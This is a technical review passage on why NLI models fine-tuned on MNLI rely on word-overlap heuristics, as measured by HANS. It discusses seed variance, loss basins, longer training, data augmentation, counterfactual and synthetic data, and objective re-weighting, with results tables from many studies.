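Researchers could recover a good deal of grammatical structure from the vectors inside pretrained models by training simple classifiers on them, a method called probing. Yet tests such as HANS suggested that fine-tuned models did not use this structure. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that whether a model comes to rely on a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted from the pretrained model's vectors and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for using it instead of a rival feature.

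On this account, a model needs more evidence before it will use a feature that is hard to extract. Whether two texts contain the same words is presumably easy to extract, while who did what to whom is harder. MNLI contains at most a few hundred pairs on which the two features lead to different answers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a model that could access semantic roles as easily as word identity might need little or no explicit evidence to prefer the structural rule. They point out that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, for example by first training the model to parse.

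The account may extend beyond training on labels. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested it on models that learn from rewards for their outputs and found the same kind of bias.

### One hundred runs from the same starting point

Copies of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI do not all behave alike, even though extractability and evidence should be the same for every copy. In the experiment with 100 copies, McCoy and colleagues gave every run the same pretrained weights and the same training pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the pairs and in the random initial weights of the classifier, which has a few thousand weights compared with the encoder's 110 million.

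On the MNLI development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, every run got 6,526 right and every run got 526 wrong. (Some of the 526 have doubtful labels, and others require counting or knowledge such as the length of a forearm.)

On the non-entailed pairs in HANS, the runs were much less alike:

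| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap group | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| – subject-object swap | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| – prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| – passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| Subsequence group | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 points |
| Constituent group | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 points |

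The random choice of test sentences cannot explain this spread. With 1,000 swaps, it would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, compared with the 17 observed.

The MNLI scores could hardly have revealed the differences. If full-overlap exceptions are as rare in the development set as in the training set, the development set contains about seven of them, and getting all seven right would raise a model's score by 0.07 points. Developers who pick the run with the best MNLI score are therefore choosing almost at random with respect to HANS performance.

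On average, runs scored highest in the overlap group, for which MNLI has 189 exceptions, then in the constituent group (58), and lowest in the subsequence group (14). Three groups are too few to establish that scores rise with the number of exceptions, and the garden-path sentences in the subsequence group also help explain its low scores.

The experiment also strengthens the argument that BERT has information it doesn't use. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and so with the same information about subjects and objects. One run scored 66% on swaps and another scored 0%, so the 0% cannot be due to information missing from those weights.

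McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many local minima, or sets of weights where no small change reduces it, and that a network with few built-in biases is about equally likely to reach any of them. The initial weights and the order of the pairs would then determine which one a training run reaches. They suggest making runs more consistent by using models with stronger built-in biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentences. They contrast the models with children, who hear very different sentences and still learn much the same grammar.

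### Two basins on the loss surface

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* tested this picture on the same 100 models. The method is to take the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two models, mix them in different proportions, and measure the loss of each mixture on MNLI. The height of the barrier between the two models is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

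where L is the loss. A toy loss with a single weight w shows the idea. If L(w) = (w² − 1)², the loss is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1. Halfway between them, at w = 0, it is 1, so the barrier has height 1. Two models on the same side of a barrier are said to be in the same basin.

The paper compared the five models that scored best on the non-entailed overlap pairs with the five that scored worst. Mixing two good models or two bad ones kept the MNLI loss low, but mixing a good model with a bad one raised it. The paper then sorted all the models into two clusters using a measure based on such increases in loss, without looking at HANS, and found that a model's position relative to the clusters predicted its score on the overlap pairs. The sharpness of the minimum, which some researchers associate with poor generalisation, predicted that score much less well.

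Models in both basins have learned a heuristic rather than how to understand the text, and the two heuristics fail on different sentences. Models in the smaller basin behave as though the texts were unordered collections of words. Those in the larger basin do better on the overlap pairs but tend to do worse on the constituent pairs, which suggests that their heuristic depends on sentence structure.

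*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by basin. This goes further than the original results, in which the basins account for only part of the long tail of HANS scores and models near the boundary between the clusters show intermediate behaviour.

The basins seem to trap some training runs, so that more training does not move the model out of the worse one. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* tested this on another task, Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. With further training, some models near the boundary moved to the better cluster, but those near the centre of the worse one became more firmly part of it. The paper did not show this for MNLI.

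### Rare counterexamples and longer training

Longer training on MNLI helps on average. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several models for up to 20 passes over the data instead of the usual three or four. They kept the version with the best MNLI development score and averaged the results of five runs.

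| Model | MNLI | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT architecture, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| Smaller BERT, as first tested on HANS | 84.0% | 53.8% |
| Smaller BERT, longer training | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| Larger BERT | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The smaller RoBERTa has the same architecture as the smaller BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text, and its HANS score is almost 12 points higher.

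Tu and colleagues argue that pretraining helps a model learn from the few counterexamples in MNLI, rather than giving it enough knowledge of language to handle sentences unlike any in MNLI. They count 727 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, compared with the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found. The counts may differ because the two papers treated punctuation or capital letters differently, but even 727 pairs are less than 0.2% of the training set.

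To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues removed more and more of the non-entailed MNLI pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell with each step. After they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pairs did not cause a comparable drop.

A cut of that size removes many thousands of pairs, far more than the 727 with full overlap. If only those 727 mattered, accuracy should have reached its lowest point much earlier. The model therefore probably also learns from pairs in which most of the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

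The counterexamples also explain why longer training helps. Tu and colleagues followed the loss of the smaller BERT on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. It fell more slowly than the average loss and took more than 15 passes to come close to zero. Accuracy on similar pairs in the development set also rose until about the tenth pass, which suggests the model was not just memorising the training pairs. Overall accuracy on the development set stopped rising around the fifth pass, so anyone who stops training when the MNLI score levels off stops while the model is still learning the exceptions. Min, Yang and Wein (2025) likewise note in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* that training the smaller BERT beyond ten passes considerably improves its HANS scores.

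How many counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. QQP has 247 pairs of questions with the same words and different meanings, but pretraining and longer training hardly helped on PAWS, a test set made of such pairs. The smaller BERT rose only from 33.5% to 36.1%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with nearly 12,000 examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex structures. Because the HANS pattern is easy to learn from a few examples, results on it may overstate how easily models overcome other heuristics. The difficulty of the PAWS pattern may also explain why some runs on QQP kept relying on the heuristic.

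Within HANS, the gains were largest in the lexical overlap group, which accounts for 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI. After longer training, the smaller BERT scored 76% in that group, 59% in the constituent group and 53% in the subsequence group.

Bhargava and colleagues found a further sign that models learn non-entailment as a set of exceptions. They took MNLI pairs on which a fine-tuned model had low confidence and added random typos to 30% of the content words. The typos reduce word overlap, so a model that follows the overlap heuristic should output "entailment" less often. Instead, the smaller BERT's accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 10 to 29 points on contradictions, depending on the kind of typo. The model may output "entailment" by default when it detects no difference between the texts, and typos can hide the differences. The choice of pairs could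 also explain part of the change, because random changes tend to raise accuracy where it starts very low.

### Larger encoders, and the same encoder twice

Bhargava and colleagues also compared encoders over a wider range of sizes. They trained each one with both a standard library and their own code, using the same kind of optimiser and similar learning rates in both.

| Encoder | Parameters | HANS, standard library | HANS, own code |
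|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-small | 29.1 million | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| Smaller BERT | 110 million | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| Larger BERT | 340 million | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 125 million | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| Larger RoBERTa | 355 million | 80.0% | 82.1% |

Going from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium raises MNLI accuracy by more than 12 points but leaves HANS accuracy at or near 50%. HANS accuracy starts to improve only at the next size up. A model can therefore become much better at MNLI without relying any less on the heuristic.

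Parameter count alone does not explain HANS scores. ALBERT-base has barely a third as many parameters as BERT-small but scores 16 to 18 points higher. ALBERT uses the same weights in several layers, so it does more processing than its parameter count suggests. The two model families also differ in pretraining, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

Most surprisingly, the smaller BERT's HANS score rose from 54% to 69% between the two results with no change in architecture, while its MNLI accuracy was about 84% both times. Published HANS scores for this model had ranged from 50.0% to 62.5%. Bhargava and colleagues trained for up to four passes with their own code and found that longer training helped, but they could not fully explain the gap. They mention batch size as a possible reason for the larger variation between runs. A 15-point gain from a new method is therefore weak evidence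 that the method works unless the baseline was trained with the same code.

Results still varied between runs after longer training. The standard deviation for the smaller BERT was 4 points over 16 runs with the custom code and 3.4 points over the five long runs by Tu and colleagues.

### Supplying the structure directly

If models have grammatical information they don't use, strengthening that information might raise HANS scores. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tried this with attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another.

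Kumon and Yanaka first looked for attention heads that track the link between a word such as "who" and the gap it leaves later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object. They ran a model on one sentence of such a pair, replaced the output of a single head with its output on the other sentence, and measured how much the prediction of the next word changed. In Pythia 1B, a small language model, the same three heads stood out across different constructions, including questions and relative clauses. Multiplying the output of these heads by up to 1.5 generally improved the model's preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum.

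For HANS, they used a different model, the instruction-following version of Gemma 3 1B, and prompted it instead of fine-tuning it on MNLI. Accuracy was 52.3% with the corresponding heads at normal strength. Multiplying the heads' output by 0.8 lowered accuracy to 51.6%, while multiplying it by 1.2 raised accuracy to 53.5% and by 1.5 to 54.9%.

Accuracy rose at every step, which suggests a real effect, but a small one. At 54.9% accuracy, the model output "entailment" only about ten percentage points more often for entailed pairs than for non-entailed ones, up from about five. Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once, and they do not report scores by label or the result of strengthening other heads for comparison.

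The gain is small partly because only six of the 30 subcases in HANS have a relative clause, the construction there that most clearly involves such a gap. If the whole 2.6-point gain came from those six, their average score would have risen by a considerable 13 points. The heads may also track sentence structure more generally, since in Pythia they improved subject-verb agreement across intervening nouns. Scores by subcase would show whether the gain is concentrated in the relative-clause subcases or spread more widely.

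Another approach is to put the structure into the input. Min and colleagues used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who did what to whom. In the graph for "The judge advised the scientist", the judge is ARG0 (the one who advises) and the scientist is ARG1 (the one who is advised). Swapping the two nouns reverses these roles. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI with different inputs and averaged ten runs for each.

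| Input | MNLI | HANS, overall | "Entailment" outputs on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 84% | 52% | 95% |
| Graph, written out as text | 74% | 51% | 98% |
| Text and written-out graph | 83% | 47% | 13% |

With only the graphs as input, BERT predicted "entailment" even more often. (One sentence in the paper's appendix has "non-entailment", but the results table shows "entailment".) Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned a new heuristic. Each item in a graph has a variable, such as "s" for the scientist, and a premise and hypothesis about the same people share most of their variables, so the model may have learned to output "entailment" when the variables match.

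They offer this only as a possibility, and their experiment does not distinguish it from a simpler explanation. The written-out graphs also contain the words "scientist" and "advise", so the old lexical overlap heuristic works on them just as it does on sentences. Randomising the variable names would show whether those names matter. The result is good evidence that an overlap-based heuristic persists when the input changes, but not that the heuristic is new.

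Adding the graph to the text had the opposite effect. BERT then output "non-entailment" for most of HANS, including pairs such as "Clearly the bankers waited" and "The bankers waited". Its MNLI accuracy was only a point lower than with text alone, yet the two models gave opposite answers to most of HANS. Neither did better than guessing by more than two points.

Min and colleagues also gave graphs to GPT-4o, a much larger model, in a prompt that asked for "yes" or "no". HANS accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. They attribute both changes to the graphs exaggerating small differences between the texts, which led the model to answer "no" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI.

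However, the extra "no" answers were mostly correct on HANS and mostly wrong on MNLI. A gain of five points on HANS is about 1,500 more correct answers, so roughly 1,600 of the 1,759 extra "no" answers must have gone to non-entailed pairs. By the same calculation, about 1,900 of the 2,274 extra "no" answers on MNLI went to entailed pairs. The difference is probably due to how the sentences are written. HANS repeats the words of the premise exactly, so where two graphs differ, the difference often affects the label. An MNLI writer may replace "everything you're looking for is available" with "everything can be found", which changes most of the graph but hardly any of the meaning.

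## Changing the training data

If MNLI contains too few exceptions to the overlap heuristic, the obvious remedy is to add more. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 subcases as HANS, without repeating any HANS pair. They then retrained their four models on MNLI plus these pairs, which made the training set about 8% larger.

| Model | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI, before and after |
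|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 94% | 98% | 96% | 26% | 74% | 100% | 72.4%, 66.0% |
| ESIM | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3%, 77.6% |
| SPINN | 92% | 100% | 99% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 67.0%, 63.9% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.1%, 84.4% |

After the training data changed, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 12% to 100%, and its accuracy on MNLI did not fall. ESIM's accuracy rose from 1% or 2% on each non-entailed group to 100%. Its architecture could therefore represent the difference between entailed and non-entailed pairs, but ESIM had not learned it from MNLI alone.

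DA, which ignores word order, still failed on most non-entailed overlap pairs, but in the constituent group it got 96% of the entailed pairs and 100% of the non-entailed pairs right, presumably by using single words such as "unless" and "certainly". A high constituent score after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that a model uses sentence structure.

### Leaving some constructions out

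BERT may have scored 100% because it stopped using the heuristic, or because it memorised 30 templates. To find out, McCoy and colleagues repeated the training five times, each time leaving six subcases out of the added pairs and testing the model on those six. The table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT trained on MNLI plus the other 24 subcases.

| Construction left out | Not entailed: MNLI alone | Not entailed: with other subcases | Entailed: MNLI alone | Entailed: with other subcases |
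|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (overlap group) | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause (overlap group) | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| "Probably" or "certainly" | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
| Clause after "said that" or "knew that" | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clause after "if" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

BERT did well on the first three constructions under both labels, although the added pairs contained no examples of exactly these types. It seems to have learned something more general than the templates. But the 100% score on clauses after "if" is misleading. BERT also labelled 97% of the entailed clauses after words like "because" as "non-entailment", so it was giving that label to nearly every clause of this kind. When trained on MNLI alone, it had distinguished some of them.

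BERT scored 0% on both entailed and non-entailed passives. McCoy and colleagues left out these two kinds of passive in different runs, whereas for every other construction in the table they left out both labels in the same run. When they left out the entailed passives ("The lawyer was advised by the actor", so "The actor advised the lawyer"), the added pairs still included 1,000 non-entailed ones. They suggest that BERT learned a new heuristic from these pairs and output "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. That would explain why accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%.

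Their explanation doesn't cover the run without the non-entailed passives. The mirror-image rule, "passive premise, therefore entailment", would produce 0% there, but so would the old overlap heuristic, since BERT had scored 0% on these pairs before. Premises with two nouns joined by "and" provide better evidence that one-sided additions create new heuristics. When the added pairs included only entailed examples of this type, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed ones fell from 39% to 8%.

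Across the 30 subcases, each tested in the run that left it out of training, BERT averaged 73% accuracy on entailed pairs and 56% on the others. It output "entailment" for entailed pairs more often than for the others by about 28 percentage points, up from nine with MNLI alone. BERT had therefore learned a good deal that carried over to new subcases, though far less than its perfect score on familiar templates suggests.

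McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparatives, which do not occur in HANS, using a 2018 dataset by Dasgupta and colleagues. A typical non-entailed pair would be "The cat is calmer than the dog" and "The dog is calmer than the cat". Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised accuracy on non-entailed comparatives from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on entailed comparatives stayed at 100%, so BERT had not just become more likely to predict "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues suspect that accuracy improved more on short sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

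### A few hundred swapped sentences

Adding 30,000 template sentences does not show how few examples would be enough. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) altered MNLI sentences to make 101, 405 or 1,215 additional training pairs. If BERT already has information about syntax but doesn't use it for NLI, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others too.

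The most effective method discarded the MNLI premise, used the hypothesis as the new premise, and swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "non-entailment". A program did this without checking the results, so some labels were doubtful. "The buyer met the seller" and "The seller met the buyer", for instance, would get the same label, although the first presumably entails the second.

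| HANS pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not entailed: subject-object swap | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Not entailed: prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Not entailed: relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Not entailed: nouns joined by "and" | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Not entailed: passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Not entailed: subsequence group | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
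| Not entailed: constituent group | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Entailed: overlap group | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Entailed: subsequence group | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Entailed: constituent group | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Whole of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

The figures without added pairs are averages over the 100 BERT runs described earlier, and the others are averages over 15 runs. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84% throughout.

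Adding about 400 pairs, or about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, was enough for BERT to classify every swap correctly. Tripling the number made little difference. BERT also improved on prepositional phrases and relative clauses, although the added pairs demonstrated only swaps. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had information about these structures and needed only a little extra training data to use it.

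The improvement hardly extended to the other two groups. In the subsequence group, adding 1,215 pairs raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 18 points but lowered it on entailed pairs by 14, so most of the change came from the model predicting "non-entailment" more often. An exception was sentences like "The judge heard the tourist resigned", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%. The model also shifted towards "non-entailment" in the overlap group, which explains why overall accuracy on HANS rose by only five or six points.

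Passives were again the hardest case. With 1,215 swaps in training, BERT output "entailment" for 87% of the non-entailed passives and only 67% of the entailed ones, which is worse than guessing. It may have learned partly to check whether two nouns keep their order, which they do in the non-entailed passive pairs but not in the entailed ones. This cannot be all that BERT learned, because it improved on the relative-clause pairs, where the nouns also keep their order. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have learned a strong representation of passives in pretraining, in which case it would need many more examples.

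Other ways of altering the sentences worked less well. With the largest set of added pairs of active and passive sentences, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs was 31%, compared with 73% for swaps. Even on passive sentences, the active-passive pairs helped less than swaps (1% against 13%). Min and colleagues suggest that a marker such as "by" may lead BERT to attend to word order only when the marker is present. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label did not reliably help. Keeping the original MNLI premise and swapping only the hypothesis gave at most 44% accuracy, perhaps because such pairs rarely have full word overlap and so do not contradict the heuristic directly.

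### Fine-tuning on symmetric pairs

For fact verification, the contrasting examples can come from Symmetric FEVER itself. Thorne and Vlachos trained models on FEVER, then fine-tuned them on the 708 development pairs of version 2, keeping the test pairs for evaluation. Brief fine-tuning on a few targeted examples is called inoculation.

Its main drawback is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the forgetting to the change in labels, because none of the symmetric pairs are labelled "not enough information". They saw a more extreme case in NLI when they trained ESIM on a set of antonym pairs that were all contradictions. The model then predicted contradiction almost always, and its MNLI accuracy fell to just above chance.

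Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) limits forgetting by making it costly to change the weights that mattered most for the original task. The loss during the second training becomes

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the loss on the symmetric pairs, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on FEVER. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions on FEVER are to that weight. Thorne and Vlachos approximate it by squaring the gradients on a sample of FEVER examples. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

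As an invented example, let λ = 2 and take two weights with F = 0.5 and F = 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 to the loss, and moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.0001. Training will therefore mostly change the second weight. If F is 1 for every weight, all changes of the same size cost the same, which is the "equal penalty" in this table of mean accuracies over five runs:

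| Training | BERT: FEVER | BERT: Symmetric, version 2 | RoBERTa: FEVER | RoBERTa: Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER only | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| FEVER and symmetric pairs mixed | 86.9% | 79.2% | 88.1% | 87.0% |
| Symmetric pairs afterwards | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| – with equal penalty | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| – with EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

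With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT gained 12.3 points on the symmetric test and lost 8.1 on FEVER. With EWC, it gained 10.3 and lost 4.7. A lower learning rate might achieve the same compromise without EWC, so Thorne and Vlachos tried a range of learning rates with and without it. For the same gain on the symmetric test, fine-tuning with EWC reduced accuracy on FEVER by less.

For RoBERTa, mixing the 708 pairs into the FEVER training set looks like the better choice if FEVER accuracy matters. It raised the symmetric score by almost nine points and caused no forgetting. BERT gained only half as much from mixing, perhaps because the symmetric pairs make up less than 1% of the mixture.

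Some of the gain from fine-tuning may come from something other than using the evidence. A model can score higher on Symmetric FEVER, and lower on FEVER, by answering "not enough information" less often. The training and test pairs also come from the same annotators and contain the same kind of invented facts. Thorne and Vlachos's starting point, an ordinary BERT, scored 74.8% on version 2, about ten points more than Utama and colleagues measured, and it is unclear why. Comparisons within Thorne and Vlachos's table are therefore safer than comparisons with other papers.

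### Contrasting evidence from Wikipedia edits

Wikipedia's edit history is a much larger source of contrasting evidence. If an editor changes the earnings listed for a film from 40 to 55 million dollars, the old sentence refutes the claim "The film earned more than 50 million dollars" and the new one supports it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* introduces the VitaminC dataset, which uses more than 100,000 such revisions.

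Training on VitaminC improved accuracy by 10% on adversarially constructed fact-verification tests, which include Symmetric FEVER, and by 6% on adversarial NLI tests. Part of the gain on Symmetric FEVER may come from training on similar pairs rather than from learning from real edits. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), annotators wrote the revisions for 163,180 of VitaminC's 488,904 pairs, or 33.4%. They followed much the same procedure as was used for the pairs in Symmetric FEVER.

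The 2026 paper avoids this problem by using only real revisions that change a number and have supported or refuted claims. Its test set includes 5,227 cases in which the changed number makes the same claim true with one version of the evidence and false with the other. The training data comes from other articles, so a model cannot have seen an earlier edit of the same page. About 47% of the real revisions change a number, which makes VitaminC well suited to testing numerical claims but less varied than its size suggests.

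### Changing as little as possible

People can also edit existing NLI pairs to change their labels. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave crowd workers pairs from SNLI and asked them to revise each pair to fit each of the other two labels, without unnecessary changes. Some workers edited only the hypothesis and others only the premise. For the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", one worker changed the hypothesis "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction.

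Each of the 1,666 original pairs led to four revised ones, giving 6,664 revised training pairs. Other workers checked the labels. The work was slow, taking about four minutes per revised sentence in trials.

Editing the premise removes cues from the original hypotheses, as new evidence does in Symmetric FEVER. Each original hypothesis appears once under each of the three labels, with its original premise and two edited ones, so no word in it can predict the label. The words in an edited hypothesis could still predict the label, because it appears with only one premise. Even so, Kaushik and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model trained on the combined data did little better than guessing.

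BERT fine-tuned on the original pairs lost more than 30 points on pairs with revised premises. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the model was trained on the revised pairs and tested on the originals, which suggests that the edited data has regularities of its own. Training on both kinds together gave good results on both, but this does not show whether the model would do better on a third kind of data that it had not seen in training.

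Minimal edits may be of limited use as training data. Workers who change as little as possible tend to make the same few kinds of edit, such as adding a negation or replacing an object, and a model may learn to look for just those. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) call the results of minimal edits simplistic. They used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on counterfactuals written by people, including on out-of-distribution tests. The experiment concerned sentiment, so it is only indirect evidence about NLI.

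Language models can write counterfactuals far more cheaply than people can, but their edits often fail to change the label. *iFlip* (2026) lets a model revise its edits repeatedly in response to feedback. This raised the rate of successful label changes by 98% on average compared with methods that make a single attempt.

### Generated pairs with fewer cues

Researchers can generate hundreds of thousands of new pairs instead of editing pairs one at a time. *IBADR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022. The method trains a language model on an existing dataset, uses it to write new pairs, and discards those that contain any of a list of known cues. The test for a cue is essentially Gardner and colleagues' z statistic. Wang and colleagues report that BERT trained on the remaining pairs scored 67.7% on HANS, compared with 61.2% for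 ordinary BERT.

This method can filter out only the cues that someone has thought to list. IBADR doesn't need a list. It trains a weak model on a small sample (2,000 MNLI pairs or 500 FEVER pairs) and treats a pair as heavily biased if this model gives the correct label a high probability. It sorts all pairs into five groups by this measure and trains a generator, based on the language model GPT-2, to write pairs for a given label and group. It then generates pairs for the less biased groups, adds them to the data, and repeats the process five times.

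| BERT trained on | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 83.9% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 56.5% | 63.8% |
| Original data and IBADR pairs | 85.2% | 71.7% | 89.6% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

Accuracy rose on both the ordinary and the shifted tests, a better result than the trade-off between FEVER and Symmetric FEVER accuracy under fine-tuning. The gain on HANS is unlikely to come from longer training on more data, although HANS scores for BERT can differ by 15 points between two training programs. When Wang and colleagues generated pairs without specifying a bias group, the HANS score was only 63.1%.

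The generator's output can also become repetitive. When Wang and colleagues always asked for examples from the least biased group, it repeatedly produced pairs in which one sentence negates the other with "not", and the HANS score was about two points lower. Choosing at random among the less biased groups produced more variety.

A less demanding method is to alter the existing pairs. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Debias NLU Datasets via Training-free Perturbations*, hide some of the words in pairs that contain a cue and have a pretrained model fill the gaps. If "nobody" is too common in contradictions, for example, the method replaces it in some contradictions and creates new entailed pairs that contain it. BERT's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 79.1% on MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, and did not fall on MNLI as a whole.

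All three methods discard generated pairs if a classifier has low confidence in their labels. Guo and colleagues use a BERT classifier trained on the original, biased data. Such a filter removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove some of the most useful pairs. For example, a correctly labelled subject-object swap would probably be discarded, because BERT trained on MNLI predicts with high confidence that the premise entails the hypothesis.

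### Llama-2 and its own synthetic data

Developers now often train language models on text that similar models wrote, usually without trying to remove cues. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected this to strengthen the overlap heuristic. They fine-tuned one copy of the language model Llama-2-7B to classify MNLI pairs and another to write new ones. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs. They repeated this with classifiers at six stages of MNLI training, from none to nearly all of the dataset.

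They predicted that MNLI accuracy would rise and HANS accuracy would fall. This clearly happened only for the classifier that had started with 20,000 MNLI pairs. The one trained on nearly all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, adding real MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding the same number of synthetic ones.

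Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased synthetic set, in which every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Training on it lowered accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS towards zero.

Their counts help explain why ordinary synthetic data did not have this effect:

| Pairs with full word overlap | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
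| MNLI | 1.64% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Synthetic | 3.85% | 0.12% | 0.24% |

With equal numbers of each label, a full-overlap pair is entailed 90% of the time in MNLI and 91% of the time in the synthetic data, so the cue is hardly more reliable in the synthetic data. Full overlap is more than twice as common there, but full-overlap pairs that are not entailed are also about twice as common. A set of 73,080 synthetic pairs would contain about 90 of these exceptions, compared with about 45 in the same number of real pairs. Work by Tu and colleagues suggests that models learn from such counterexamples. But some of the 90 may not be real exceptions, because Zhang and Pavlick did not filter out pairs with wrong labels.

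## Changing the training objective

Adding contrasting pairs to the training data works only if someone can produce them. Researchers can instead keep the data and change the loss, so that a model gains less from learning a cue. Methods for doing this differ mainly in how much a developer must know about the cue in advance.

### Re-weighting the claims

Schuster and colleagues assumed that the cues are words and phrases in the claim. They gave each FEVER training example i a weight of 1 + αᵢ, where αᵢ cannot be negative. For each phrase j and label c, the weights determine a share:

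bⱼᶜ = (total weight of claims with phrase j and label c) / (total weight of claims with phrase j).

They then searched for the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term is large when many phrases are each strongly associated with one label. With three labels, a phrase adds least to this term when each label's share is one third. The second term, scaled by λ, keeps the weights from growing too large. Training then multiplies each example's loss by 1 + αᵢ.

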